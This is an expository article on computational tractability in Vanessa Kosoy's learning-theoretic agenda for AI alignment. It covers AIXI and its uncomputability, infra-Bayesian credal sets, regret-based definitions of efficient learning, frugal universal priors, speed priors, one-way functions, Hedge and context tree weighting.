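# Computational Tractability and Efficiently Learnable Priors in the Learning-Theoretic Agenda

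## The learning-theoretic agenda and the cost of ideal reasoning

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in theoretical computer science. It seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Vanessa Kosoy first described the programme in 2018 and reported on its status in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy defined an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to build long-term plans. This definition includes humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. Most of the programme's tools come from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data and computation a learner needs to predict or act well.

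The theory starts from ideal agents that no computer can run. Kosoy lists five problems with them, the first being the amount of computation they need. The other four are proving that an agent does well in its own world and not only on average over many, letting it value things it cannot observe, stopping it from treating its own position in the universe as privileged, and working out which real systems are agents and what they want. Progress on those four would still leave an agent that nobody can build unless the first problem is also solved.

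### Why prove theorems about agents

Kosoy's model is cryptography. A cryptographer proves a protocol secure under stated assumptions, and engineers then have to check that the assumptions hold in the real system. They can still fail, for example when a user chooses a birthday as a password. But checking a list of assumptions is better than trusting a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may hide an unstated assumption. Kosoy thinks experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether a result on today's systems carries over to larger ones, or to new architectures and domains. A theory can also help people who never calculate with it, much as the concepts of heat and entropy help people who design engines.

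The programme concentrates on agents because Kosoy thinks both the danger and the remedy lie in AIs that model the world and plan, whether for bad goals or good ones. A more contentious argument accompanies this one, and it concerns any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. An AI that lacks that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AIs. If an AI has it, its designers don't know how or why, and since alignment is a small target, they have probably missed. The first half of the argument assumes that an aligned AI has to serve as a defence against unaligned ones, which Kosoy believes, as the Petillo interview makes plain. The second half assumes that designers who don't understand how an AI works will usually fail to align it, which anyone who hopes to align AI by training and testing will deny.

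One reviewer of the 2023 report thought that safety work in this mathematical tradition was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Another asked what the large numbers of automated researchers were supposed to do, and suggested Kosoy's problems as a possibility.

A small organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), works on the programme. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, lists Kosoy and Alexander Appel as the team and puts spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The funders included Britain's Advanced Research+Invention Agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several philanthropic funds. The appeal raised nothing. Vinayak Pathak also gives CORAL as an affiliation in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), written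 with Kosoy.

CORAL names three areas of current work. The first, compositional learning theory, is the study of how a learner can use the fact that the world is made of parts to need exponentially less data and computation. Kosoy hopes that it may also explain why deep learning generalizes. The second is metacognitive agents, which act in and observe the outside world but can also run any program through an internal interface and observe its output. Work on them is meant to cover reasoning about logic and about the agent's own thinking. The third is the theory of several agents learning about one another.

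### AIXI in three steps

The agenda starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in rounds. In each round, it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward.

Its first ingredient is a prior, a set of weights on hypotheses before any data arrive. The hypotheses are all the programs, in a fixed universal programming language, that could be producing the observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program weighs about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. This is the Solomonoff prior, which formalizes Occam's razor.

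AIXI then does a Bayesian update after each round. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has just observed, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

Finally, AIXI plans by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. For each policy, AIXI calculates the total future reward under each surviving program and averages these totals using the programs' weights. It then follows the policy with the highest average.

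All three steps are intractable. The list of programs is infinite. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no algorithm can tell in general which ones, so no computer can carry out the update exactly. Planning would be infeasible even if the updated weights were already known. With two actions and two possible observations per round, there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible histories over fifty rounds, and a direct search has to consider them all. Limiting the programs' running time makes the agent computable, but it is typically still far too slow.

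### Worst cases over sets of distributions

AIXI has another weakness, which is relevant to how much computation ideal reasoning requires. Guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, the set of descriptions the learner considers. For AIXI, this means that the universe must be computable. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism as a way to handle cases where this assumption fails.

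An infra-Bayesian hypothesis need not pin down one probability distribution. It can give a credal set, a nonempty set of distributions that is closed (it contains its own limit points) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). The agent then judges a policy by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set would give it. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy compared this to imagining an adversary who picks the distribution. If h(π) is the credal set that hypothesis h assigns to policy π, the best value that the agent can secure under h is

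V(h) = max over policies π of [ min over distributions P in h(π) of the expected reward under P ].

Suppose a machine will either work or fail tomorrow, and the agent knows only that the probability p of its working is between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent can bet that the machine will work, bet that it will fail, or take a sure 52. Either bet pays 100 if it is correct and nothing otherwise.

| Option | Expected reward | Worst p | Worst-case value | Value at p = 0.55 |
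|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the machine | 100p | 0.4 | 40 | 55 |
| Bet against it | 100(1 − p) | 0.7 | 30 | 45 |
| Take the sure payment | 52 | any | 52 | 52 |

A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.55, would bet on the machine, while the infra-Bayesian agent takes the 52. The worst p differs from bet to bet, so the agent has to redo the minimization for each option it considers.

The pessimism applies only within a hypothesis, and the agent can still learn which hypotheses hold. Suppose the class also contains the narrower hypothesis that p lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and suppose this hypothesis is true. Betting on the machine then guarantees an average of 60. An agent that plays the game every day and learns well must average at least 60 in the long run, so it cannot keep taking 52.

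None of this reduces the computation that ideal reasoning requires. A single probability distribution is a credal set with one member, so Bayesian planning is a special case of infra-Bayesian planning, and a fast method for the general problem would also be a fast method for the Bayesian one. An infra-Bayesian agent built on AIXI's programs still has the infinite list, the impossible update and the exponential tree of futures, and it must also solve a minimization inside the maximization. The minimization itself is sometimes easy. In the linear problem for which Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner, it is a familiar kind of convex problem. But they also found that several small generalizations of that problem make the combined max-min problem NP-hard.

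### What counts as efficient

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. "Efficient" and "tractable" both mean polynomial time here. This standard is generous, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps meets it, but it keeps efficient procedures efficient when one calls another.

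A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether all those checkable problems can also be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe they cannot, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971, as Maier (2026) recounts in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. So a proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for it only if P and NP differ.

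It also concerns the hardest inputs, which might be rare. To study hardness on typical inputs, theorists often use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, though nobody has proved that any exist, and a proof that they do would settle P versus NP. They matter directly to the agenda because recent research connects their existence to the hardness of finding the shortest program that produces given data within a time limit. A time-limited AIXI must do roughly this kind of search for short, fast programs.

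Two different tasks can be hard for an agent. Planning means finding a good policy when the true hypothesis is known. Learning means acting or predicting well when it is not known in advance. The usual measure of learning is regret, the reward that a learner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Over T rounds of a repeated decision with true hypothesis h, Kosoy and Pathak define it as

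R(T) = T · V(h) − expected total reward over the T rounds.

Regret is the number of points a learner loses relative to a player who knows h but not which of the permitted distributions the adversary will choose. A learner that loses one point per round has a regret of T after T rounds and has learned nothing. Regret is called sublinear if the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. For example, a learner with a regret of √T loses about 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million.

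When planning is computationally hard, learning generally is too, because a fast learner could be used to plan quickly. Given a known hypothesis, one can simulate the environment, run the learner in the simulation and use the policy it settles on. The converse does not hold, since Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

Their definition of an efficient learner has two parts. Write n for the length of the problem's description. The time that the learner takes to choose its next action must be polynomial in n and T. And there must be a constant a > 0 such that

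R(T) ≤ (a polynomial in n) × T^(1−a).

The exponent matters because requiring only polynomial time and sublinear regret would allow Pitt's delaying trick, in which a learner postpones a long computation until it has so much data that the computation time counts as polynomial in the amount of data.

A learner that needs 2^n steps of computation before it can act sensibly can still formally qualify as efficient. It can play arbitrarily for the first 2^n rounds and only then do the computation. By then T is at least 2^n, so the computation takes at most T steps and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in T. With rewards between 0 and 1, the arbitrary rounds add at most 2^n to its regret. If its regret afterward is √T, the total is at most 2^n + √T, which is sublinear in T for any fixed n. Yet with n = 100, the learner does nothing useful for the first 10^30 rounds.

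The definition rules out the trick because at T = 2^n the regret can be as large as 2^n, and the definition allows only a polynomial in n times 2^((1−a)n), which is smaller by a factor that grows exponentially in n. A slightly weaker definition, such as one that allowed a regret of n × T / log₂ T, would still require sublinear regret but would not rule out the trick. For every T up to 2^n, log₂ T is at most n, so this bound is at least T and the idle learner satisfies it. The factor in n also has to be polynomial, because an arbitrary function of n could be large enough to allow a regret of 2^n.

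The trick comes from older work on identification in the limit, a model of learning introduced in 1967 in which the learner sees an endless stream of examples and only has to settle on a right answer eventually. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) contains a clean version. The learner tests candidate programs in order against the data until it has used up a polynomial budget of steps, then returns the first candidate it has not discarded. The budget grows with the data, so the learner eventually discards all the wrong candidates ahead of the right one. Until then, its answers may contradict data it already has. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014) treats such delays as a general device for making each step fast. According to *Efficiency in the Identification in the Limit Learning Paradigm* (Eyraud, Heinz and Yoshinaka, 2016), how to build a sensible notion of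 efficiency into the model was still an open problem nearly fifty years after its introduction. The problem is easier for a learner that gathers reward, because the rounds it wastes count toward its regret.

### A frugal universal prior

Kosoy calls a good replacement for AIXI's prior a "frugal universal prior". The 2023 report lists four properties that such a prior should have.

1. It formalizes Occam's razor, with higher probability for hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
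2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an approximately optimal policy is feasible to find. Kosoy suggests reading "feasible" as polynomial time in the length of the history and the length of the hypothesis's description.
4. If one assumes away irreversible mistakes, some feasible algorithm learns the hypotheses with a good regret bound. Kosoy thinks this probably strictly stronger than the demand for feasible planning.

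Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "length of the description", because a short description can specify a world with a huge number of states. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them given the agent's action. For an MDP without special structure, both the time to plan and the data needed to learn grow with the number of states. A world of 100 objects, each in one of two conditions, has 2^100 states, yet its description may fit on a page if the objects behave in regular ways. The time and data that an algorithm for a frugal universal prior needs must scale with the length of that description rather than the number of states.

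One of Kosoy's examples shows that no regret bound can depend only polynomially on an environment's description length and the time needed to travel between its states. An agent types binary digits into a terminal. After n digits, the terminal gives a reward if the string is the password and clears the screen otherwise. The rules and the password together take little more than n bits to describe, and the agent can get from any state to any other in roughly n steps. But it must try about 2^n strings before it finds the password, and more computation doesn't help, because the agent has no information from which to work the password out. A class that contains every such game therefore has no efficient learner in Kosoy and Pathak's sense.

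Some priors do allow near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time. The standard ones cover MDPs with few states. Stronger ones cover MDPs whose behaviour is linear in a known set of features, or in the richer features supplied by a kernel (a function that measures similarity between inputs). Kosoy has three objections to all of these priors. First, they assume a world without traps, which are transitions that can leave the agent permanently worse off, but the real world has traps, such as jumping off a cliff. Second, they usually contain nothing like Occam's razor, so an MDP with a regular pattern gets no more weight than a random table of the same size. Third, they are too poor to express a sophisticated model of the real world. The third problem looks the hardest to solve, because richness is what made AIXI's programs unmanageable.

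Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning is already a learning algorithm for the frugal universal prior. Deep learning succeeds on many real problems, even though theorems show that neural networks cannot learn certain functions in reasonable time. One possible explanation is that the real world mostly falls in some learnable class that nobody has described mathematically. Kosoy nevertheless gives deep learning theory a low priority, partly because academic researchers already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable as well as better understood. CORAL's own approach uses compositional languages, which are formal languages that build large models from small parts by a few fixed operations. The group has published several papers on regret since 2023, but in a later review of the report Kosoy described the search for a frugal language as "still very much open".

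### Why tractable hypotheses are usually false

Even with a prior that met all four demands, an agent's hypothesis class would probably not contain the truth. To act near-optimally for its prior, an agent typically has to be able to find a good policy for each hypothesis. That usually means it can also simulate each hypothesis, since planning is normally harder than simulation. For example, a computer can simulate a partially observable MDP, whose state the agent sees only through its observations, in polynomial time, but finding an approximately optimal policy for one is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as bad as NP-hard. The connection between planning and simulation is not a theorem, because there are exceptions. If a world computes an impenetrable cipher in the background and rewards the agent for pressing a green button, the best policy is trivial even though the world is hard to simulate.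 Kosoy calls such cases degenerate.

The world, however, contains things the agent cannot simulate, including itself. The agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it needs more computing power than any one of them. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy concluded that it is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Other agents raise the same difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that achieves low regret against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's learning strategy has to be outside it, and none of Alice's hypotheses describes him. Giving Alice more computing power doesn't help if Bob gets more too.

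Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which ensure only that the learner will do about as well as the best member of some class, whatever the truth is. These guarantees are hard to achieve. Even in supervised learning, where the learner only predicts labels from examples, some natural problems are easy in the realizable case but intractable in the agnostic one. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic problem usually requires too much data to solve, however much computing power the learner has.

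Credal sets offer another way around this problem, which may justify the extra minimization they require. A hypothesis can leave unspecified whatever the agent lacks the resources to model. For example, an agent might trade against a rival too complicated to simulate, but it can still consider the hypothesis that the rival's average price stays between 9 and 11. The matching credal set contains every distribution over prices with an average in that range. If the rival's average does stay in the range, the hypothesis is true, however intricate the rival's reasoning. The agent's hypothesis class can therefore include a true hypothesis without a full description of the world. The agent gets a weaker guarantee in return, which is that in the long run it will do about as well as someone who knew only the range and prepared for the worst prices it allows.

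## Solomonoff induction and AIXI with a time limit

The most direct way to make AIXI usable is to limit how long its programs may run. A computer can approximate some uncomputable quantities, so how much this limit must achieve depends on how far AIXI is from being computable.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

A quantity is limit computable if some program prints an endless series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value. For example, to guess whether a program ever halts, we can start with "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but we can't always tell whether a "no" will change. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) argue that any definition of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond that.

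They place AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the Solomonoff prior, in the arithmetical hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by the help a computer would need to solve them. Level Δ1 contains everything an ordinary computer can compute. Level Δ2 contains what it could compute with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program halts. The problems in Δ2 are exactly the limit-computable ones. Level Δ3 contains what it could compute with a stronger oracle, which reports whether programs that can consult a halting oracle halt.

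Solomonoff induction is in Δ2, which means that a computer can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to each of its predictions. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, where a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L). A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a running total once it has printed x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, so its estimate can rise or fall, but it also converges.

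Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows with a short argument that no computer can calculate these predictions exactly. If one could, it could also print a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M assigns a probability of at most one half. M would then assign the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But if the program that prints this sequence is 500 bits long, M must assign the first t bits a probability of at least 2^(−500) for every t, which contradicts the first bound once t reaches 501.

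*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses nearly the same argument to show that AIXI is not computable. Given a computable version of AIXI, one can build a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 every round after the agent first deviates. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own policy. But this environment keeps a positive weight in the prior, so the expected value of deviating never falls below some fixed positive number. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

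Choosing between actions adds a further difficulty, because a computer that keeps refining its estimates of two actions' values can never confirm that the values are exactly equal. The best upper bound for exact AIXI is therefore Δ3. An agent that accepts any action within a small ε of the best doesn't need to detect ties, and Leike and Hutter prove that such an agent is limit computable. The ε can shrink towards zero over time.

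To get this result, Leike and Hutter had to repair Hutter's original definition of value, which counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Under that definition, an agent choosing between an action that gives a reward of 1 before the environment ends and one that gives 0.01 followed by nothing for eternity would choose the second. With an infinite horizon and some choices of universal language, even the ε-optimal version of that agent is not limit computable. The repaired definition counts every reward the agent receives. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, AIXI is not limit computable, but the lower bound that Leike and Hutter list for exact AIXI under the repaired definition is weaker, establishing only that, with a particular universal language, exact AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem.

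Limit computability is of little practical use. Hutter acknowledges in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that nobody can tell when the output has settled and that convergence is extremely slow.

### Trying every program

Levin search is a general method for problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as factoring a number. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, it runs all programs at once, gives each program of L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If some L-bit program solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^L times as long as running that program and checking its output. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search matches the best algorithm up to a constant factor, even when that algorithm is unknown.

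Levin search's running time is exponential in the length of the program that finds the answer, but a frugal universal prior would need it to be polynomial. If a 30-bit program would find the answer in one second, Levin search may need 2^30 seconds, or 34 years.

Hutter reduced the factor to 5 with an algorithm that searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and runs the fastest program it has found so far. It also handles problems whose answers are slow to check. But its running time still has exponentially large lower-order terms, above all an additive constant of more than 2^P steps, where P is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of only 125 characters of plain text has P = 1,000, and 2^1000 is about 10^301. Hutter presents the result partly as a warning that asymptotic notation hides such constants.

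Levin search does not cover reinforcement learning, since there is no quick check that a policy is the best one. Hutter's time-limited agent, AIXItl, uses proofs here as well. The letters t and l stand for the limits on a program's time per round and its length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out the procedure:

1. Go through all strings of P bits and keep those that prove, for some program, that it never overestimates its future reward. The standard is the expected reward under AIXI's prior.
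2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each round, run every remaining program for at most t steps. Each prints an action and an estimate of future reward. If a program runs out of time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a program that always printed an enormous estimate would win every round. The proofs also limit the guarantee to programs that have a short enough proof. AIXItl does at least as well as any such program within the limits, measured by these estimates, but it may do worse than a program that acts well and cannot justify its actions with a high estimate.

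Each round takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, and t is a billion, a round takes about 1.3 × 10^39 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need 40 trillion years, or about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Before the first round, the search for proofs takes about P² × 2^P steps. This is normally the larger number, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

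AIXItl removes one source of exponential running time, the search through AIXI's tree of possible futures, by leaving the planning to the programs it runs. A simpler design that keeps AIXI's average over environments and limits only their length and running time still has to do that search.

### Weighing programs by their speed

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, has no time cutoff but gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) introduced a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* and worked out how well both priors predict and how long they take to compute. In the variant, a program of L bits that needs t steps to print the data has weight 2^(−L)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. A 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps therefore has the same weight as a 40-bit program that takes 2^10.

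| Prior | Weight of a program | Time to compute, by known methods | Data it provably predicts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−L) | uncomputable | any computable distribution |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−2L)/t, up to a constant | exponential | deterministic polynomial-time sequences |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−L)/t | doubly exponential | any distribution a computer can estimate in polynomial time |

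The variant's expected loss over n symbols exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true distribution by at most the order of √(n log n). It makes about log n errors on a deterministic sequence. Filan and colleagues also prove this logarithmic error bound for Schmidhuber's prior, but it remained open whether that prior predicts random data well. A program for random data must specify the random outcomes, and Schmidhuber's prior penalizes those bits twice.

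The double penalty makes the prior faster to compute. To compute either prior, one runs programs in phases, with phase k taking about k × 2^k steps, until the remaining programs can add little. For Schmidhuber's prior, the remainder after k phases is at most 2^(−k), so a string of n symbols takes about 2n phases and 2^(2n) steps. For the variant, the remainder shrinks only as 2/k, so the same string takes about 2^n phases and 2^(2^n) steps, or roughly 10^308 steps when n is ten.

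A faster predictor may exist, but it cannot run in polynomial time and still guarantee only about log n errors on every polynomial-time sequence. If it could, a polynomial-time program could run the predictor and output a symbol that contradicts each prediction. The predictor would then be wrong about every symbol of a polynomial-time sequence. This is a form of the problem from the previous section, in which an agent is too big for its own hypothesis class.

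Filan and colleagues also report, more encouragingly, that computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time along a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. But their bound on the computation steps includes a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of that program. This factor counts as a constant because L doesn't grow with the data, even though it is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program.

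They contrast speed priors with a predictor that Vovk described in 1989, which runs in polynomial time. It fixes a polynomial time limit in advance and, on n symbols of data, considers only hypotheses whose programs are about log n bits long or shorter. There are only polynomially many such programs. As in Pitt's delaying trick, longer hypotheses have to wait for more data. If the limit is exactly log₂ n bits, the predictor considers a 100-bit hypothesis only after 2^100 symbols.

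### One-way functions and the shortest fast program

All these methods take time exponential in the length of the program, and results from cryptography suggest that cleverer algorithms would not avoid this. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. It can be computed by trying every program up to about n bits long, but that takes exponential time.

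*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps, for any constant ε > 0.

The hardness of K^t yields a one-way function that takes a length ℓ and a program, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and the result. Anyone who could invert it could compute K^t(x) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter found an ℓ-bit program for x.

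The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which can be built from one-way functions and stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. A generator's output can be described briefly by the seed and the generator, while a random string almost never has a short description, so an algorithm that computes K^t would distinguish the two. But an algorithm that errs on a small fraction of strings might err on the generator's outputs. Liu and Pass avoid this by constructing a generator whose outputs are spread so widely that the algorithm cannot be wrong about most of them.

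This theorem has limited implications for learning. A learner needs short programs for data that have them, but the theorem concerns uniformly random strings, which have no pattern to learn. A rough answer is also trivial for these strings. If they are 1,000 bits long, the answer "1,000" is within about 20 bits of the truth for all but one in a million.

*The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) contains the more relevant theorem. If one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can generate N-bit strings that each have a fast program of only about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. With N = 10,000, a program of about 100 bits would exist, but an efficient search would almost never find one of even 5,000 bits. The theorem holds only for large enough N, so these numbers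 are an illustration. The hardness applies to some data that are easy to generate, but not necessarily to typical data from nature.

If one-way functions exist, there is also no efficient universal predictor, even one that predicts without finding the program. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) recounts that this holds even if the predictor makes polynomially many observations and is allowed a constant error. A predictor that beat chance on the next bit of a pseudorandom generator's output would distinguish that output from random bits.

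Conversely, Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* constructs a polynomial-time counterpart of Solomonoff induction, assuming that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to approximate. It predicts the output of any unknown randomized program in time polynomial in that program's running time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit bounds on the data required. Hirahara and Nanashima's earlier *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* shows that strong universal learners exist if one-way functions do not. Roughly, then, efficient prediction over all fast programs is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

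### Networks trained on random programs

The cryptographic obstacle does not apply to sampling. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that the probabilities of a universal distribution can be computed efficiently roughly if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Its method avoids this problem by using only approximate samples from a time-bounded version of the distribution. Sampling takes little compute, since one can feed coin tosses to a universal machine as its program and stop it after a fixed time.

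Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues had already used such samples in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) to train neural networks, including transformers, to predict the next symbol in the outputs of randomly generated programs. A network that minimized its expected prediction loss on these data would make the same predictions as a Bayesian average over the programs, without listing them. Larger networks came closer to those predictions, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks.

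A low average loss is limited evidence of universality, because a network can fail completely on rare programs with no visible effect on the average. For example, a pseudorandom generator that takes 1,000 bits to write appears about once in 10^301 samples. If one-way functions exist, every efficiently trained network must fail on such generators. The experiment supports the hope that a network can predict many of the simpler patterns that short programs produce.

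### Limits that ignore the language

Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that time limits work badly "perhaps because such bounds are extraneous to the compositional properties of the language". A limit of t steps has little to do with how programs combine, since two programs may each finish within t steps but exceed the limit when one calls the other in a loop. A limit also doesn't make similar programs behave similarly. Changing one bit can produce unrelated behaviour, so a learner finds out little about one program by running another, and general search methods end up trying programs one by one.

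Averaging over a huge class can take little computation if its members share parts that a learner can evaluate once, as in context tree weighting. Kosoy's compositional languages are meant to stay tractable because of their own rules, without an external limit. If one-way functions exist, a language that can describe pseudorandom generators as briefly as an ordinary programming language will include hypotheses that no efficient learner can learn. A frugal language must then either exclude those hypotheses or make their descriptions very long.

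## Averaging over a huge number of hypotheses

A learner that averages over many hypotheses needs little extra data for each added hypothesis, and its difficulties are mostly computational. Prediction with expert advice is the simplest setting that shows this. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of N experts, and every expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1. The learner incurs the loss of the expert it picked. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight.

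### Hedge and the Bayesian mixture

The standard algorithm is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a fixed learning rate.

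The proof that this works is based on the experts' total weight, which shrinks whenever the learner's expected loss is high but can never fall below the weight of the best expert. The learner therefore cannot do much worse than that expert. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that with η = √(2 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most √(2T ln N). *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) states that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than √(T log N).

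This regret bound grows slowly with the number of experts, N. Over a million rounds, it is about 3,700 for 1,000 experts and 11,800 for 2^100 experts, so multiplying the number of experts by about 10^27 only triples it. If the experts are all the hypotheses with descriptions of L bits, then N is at most 2^L, and the bound grows only as the square root of L. A frugal universal prior needs a bound of this kind. But Hedge stores and updates a weight for every expert, so its running time grows with N, and no computer can update 2^100 weights.

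Bayesian averaging is a special case. Suppose each expert assigns a probability to every possible observation, and its loss is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, the factor e^(−loss) is p, and multiplying each weight by p is Bayes' rule. The learner then predicts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities instead of picking one expert.

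*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that under log loss, the regret of a mixture over N experts is at most ln N, however long the data. This is because the mixture gives the whole sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best expert gives it, so its total loss is at most ln N higher. If the experts start with unequal weights, the regret relative to an expert with prior weight w is at most ln(1/w). Solomonoff induction is the same algorithm with programs as the experts, so its regret relative to a program with weight 2^(−L) is at most L bits.

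### Context tree weighting

For some classes, the learner can compute the Bayesian mixture exactly without going through the hypotheses one by one. In the classic example, from data compression, *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) averages over a huge class of models of a binary sequence.

Each model is a tree that determines how much of the recent past matters for the next bit. At its root, the tree either stops or splits on the last bit. Each branch then either stops or splits on the bit before that, and so on down to a maximum depth D. Each point where the tree stops is a leaf, which has its own unknown probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree might use only the last bit when that bit is 0, but the last two bits when it is 1.

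A tree of depth at most D is either a single root or a root with two trees of depth at most D − 1 below it, so the number of trees obeys a(D) = a(D−1)² + 1, with a(0) = 1. The next values, also listed in the OEIS, are 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330, and there are about 1.44 × 10^181 trees of depth at most 10. But computing the mixture over all 458,330 trees of depth at most 5 requires only one full tree with 63 nodes, and each new bit changes six of them.

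Every node of the full tree keeps two counts, the number of zeros (a) and ones (b) that have followed its context. Its own estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, a Bayesian mixture over all possible biases of a coin. Its log loss over n bits is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than that of the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight, according to *Context Tree Switching* (2011). The product of a node's successive estimates is the KT probability of all the bits recorded at that node, and it depends only on the two counts.

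The algorithm then combines the nodes from the bottom up. At the maximum depth, a node's weighted probability P_w is its KT probability. Everywhere else,

P_w(node) = ½ × KT(node) + ½ × P_w(child 0) × P_w(child 1).

The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that split on the previous bit. The value at the root is the probability the whole mixture gives to the data. The two factors of 1/2 amount to a prior in which a fair coin flip at each node above the maximum depth determines whether the tree stops there. A tree that requires c flips has weight 2^(−c), so larger trees have less weight.

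Take D = 2 and the string 01010101. The first two bits only supply a context, which leaves six bits to predict.

| Node | Zeros seen | Ones seen | KT probability | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 | 3 | 5/1024 | 105/2048 |
| Last bit 0 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Last bit 1 | 3 | 0 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Last two bits 10 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Last two bits 01 | 3 | 0 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
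| Last two bits 00 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

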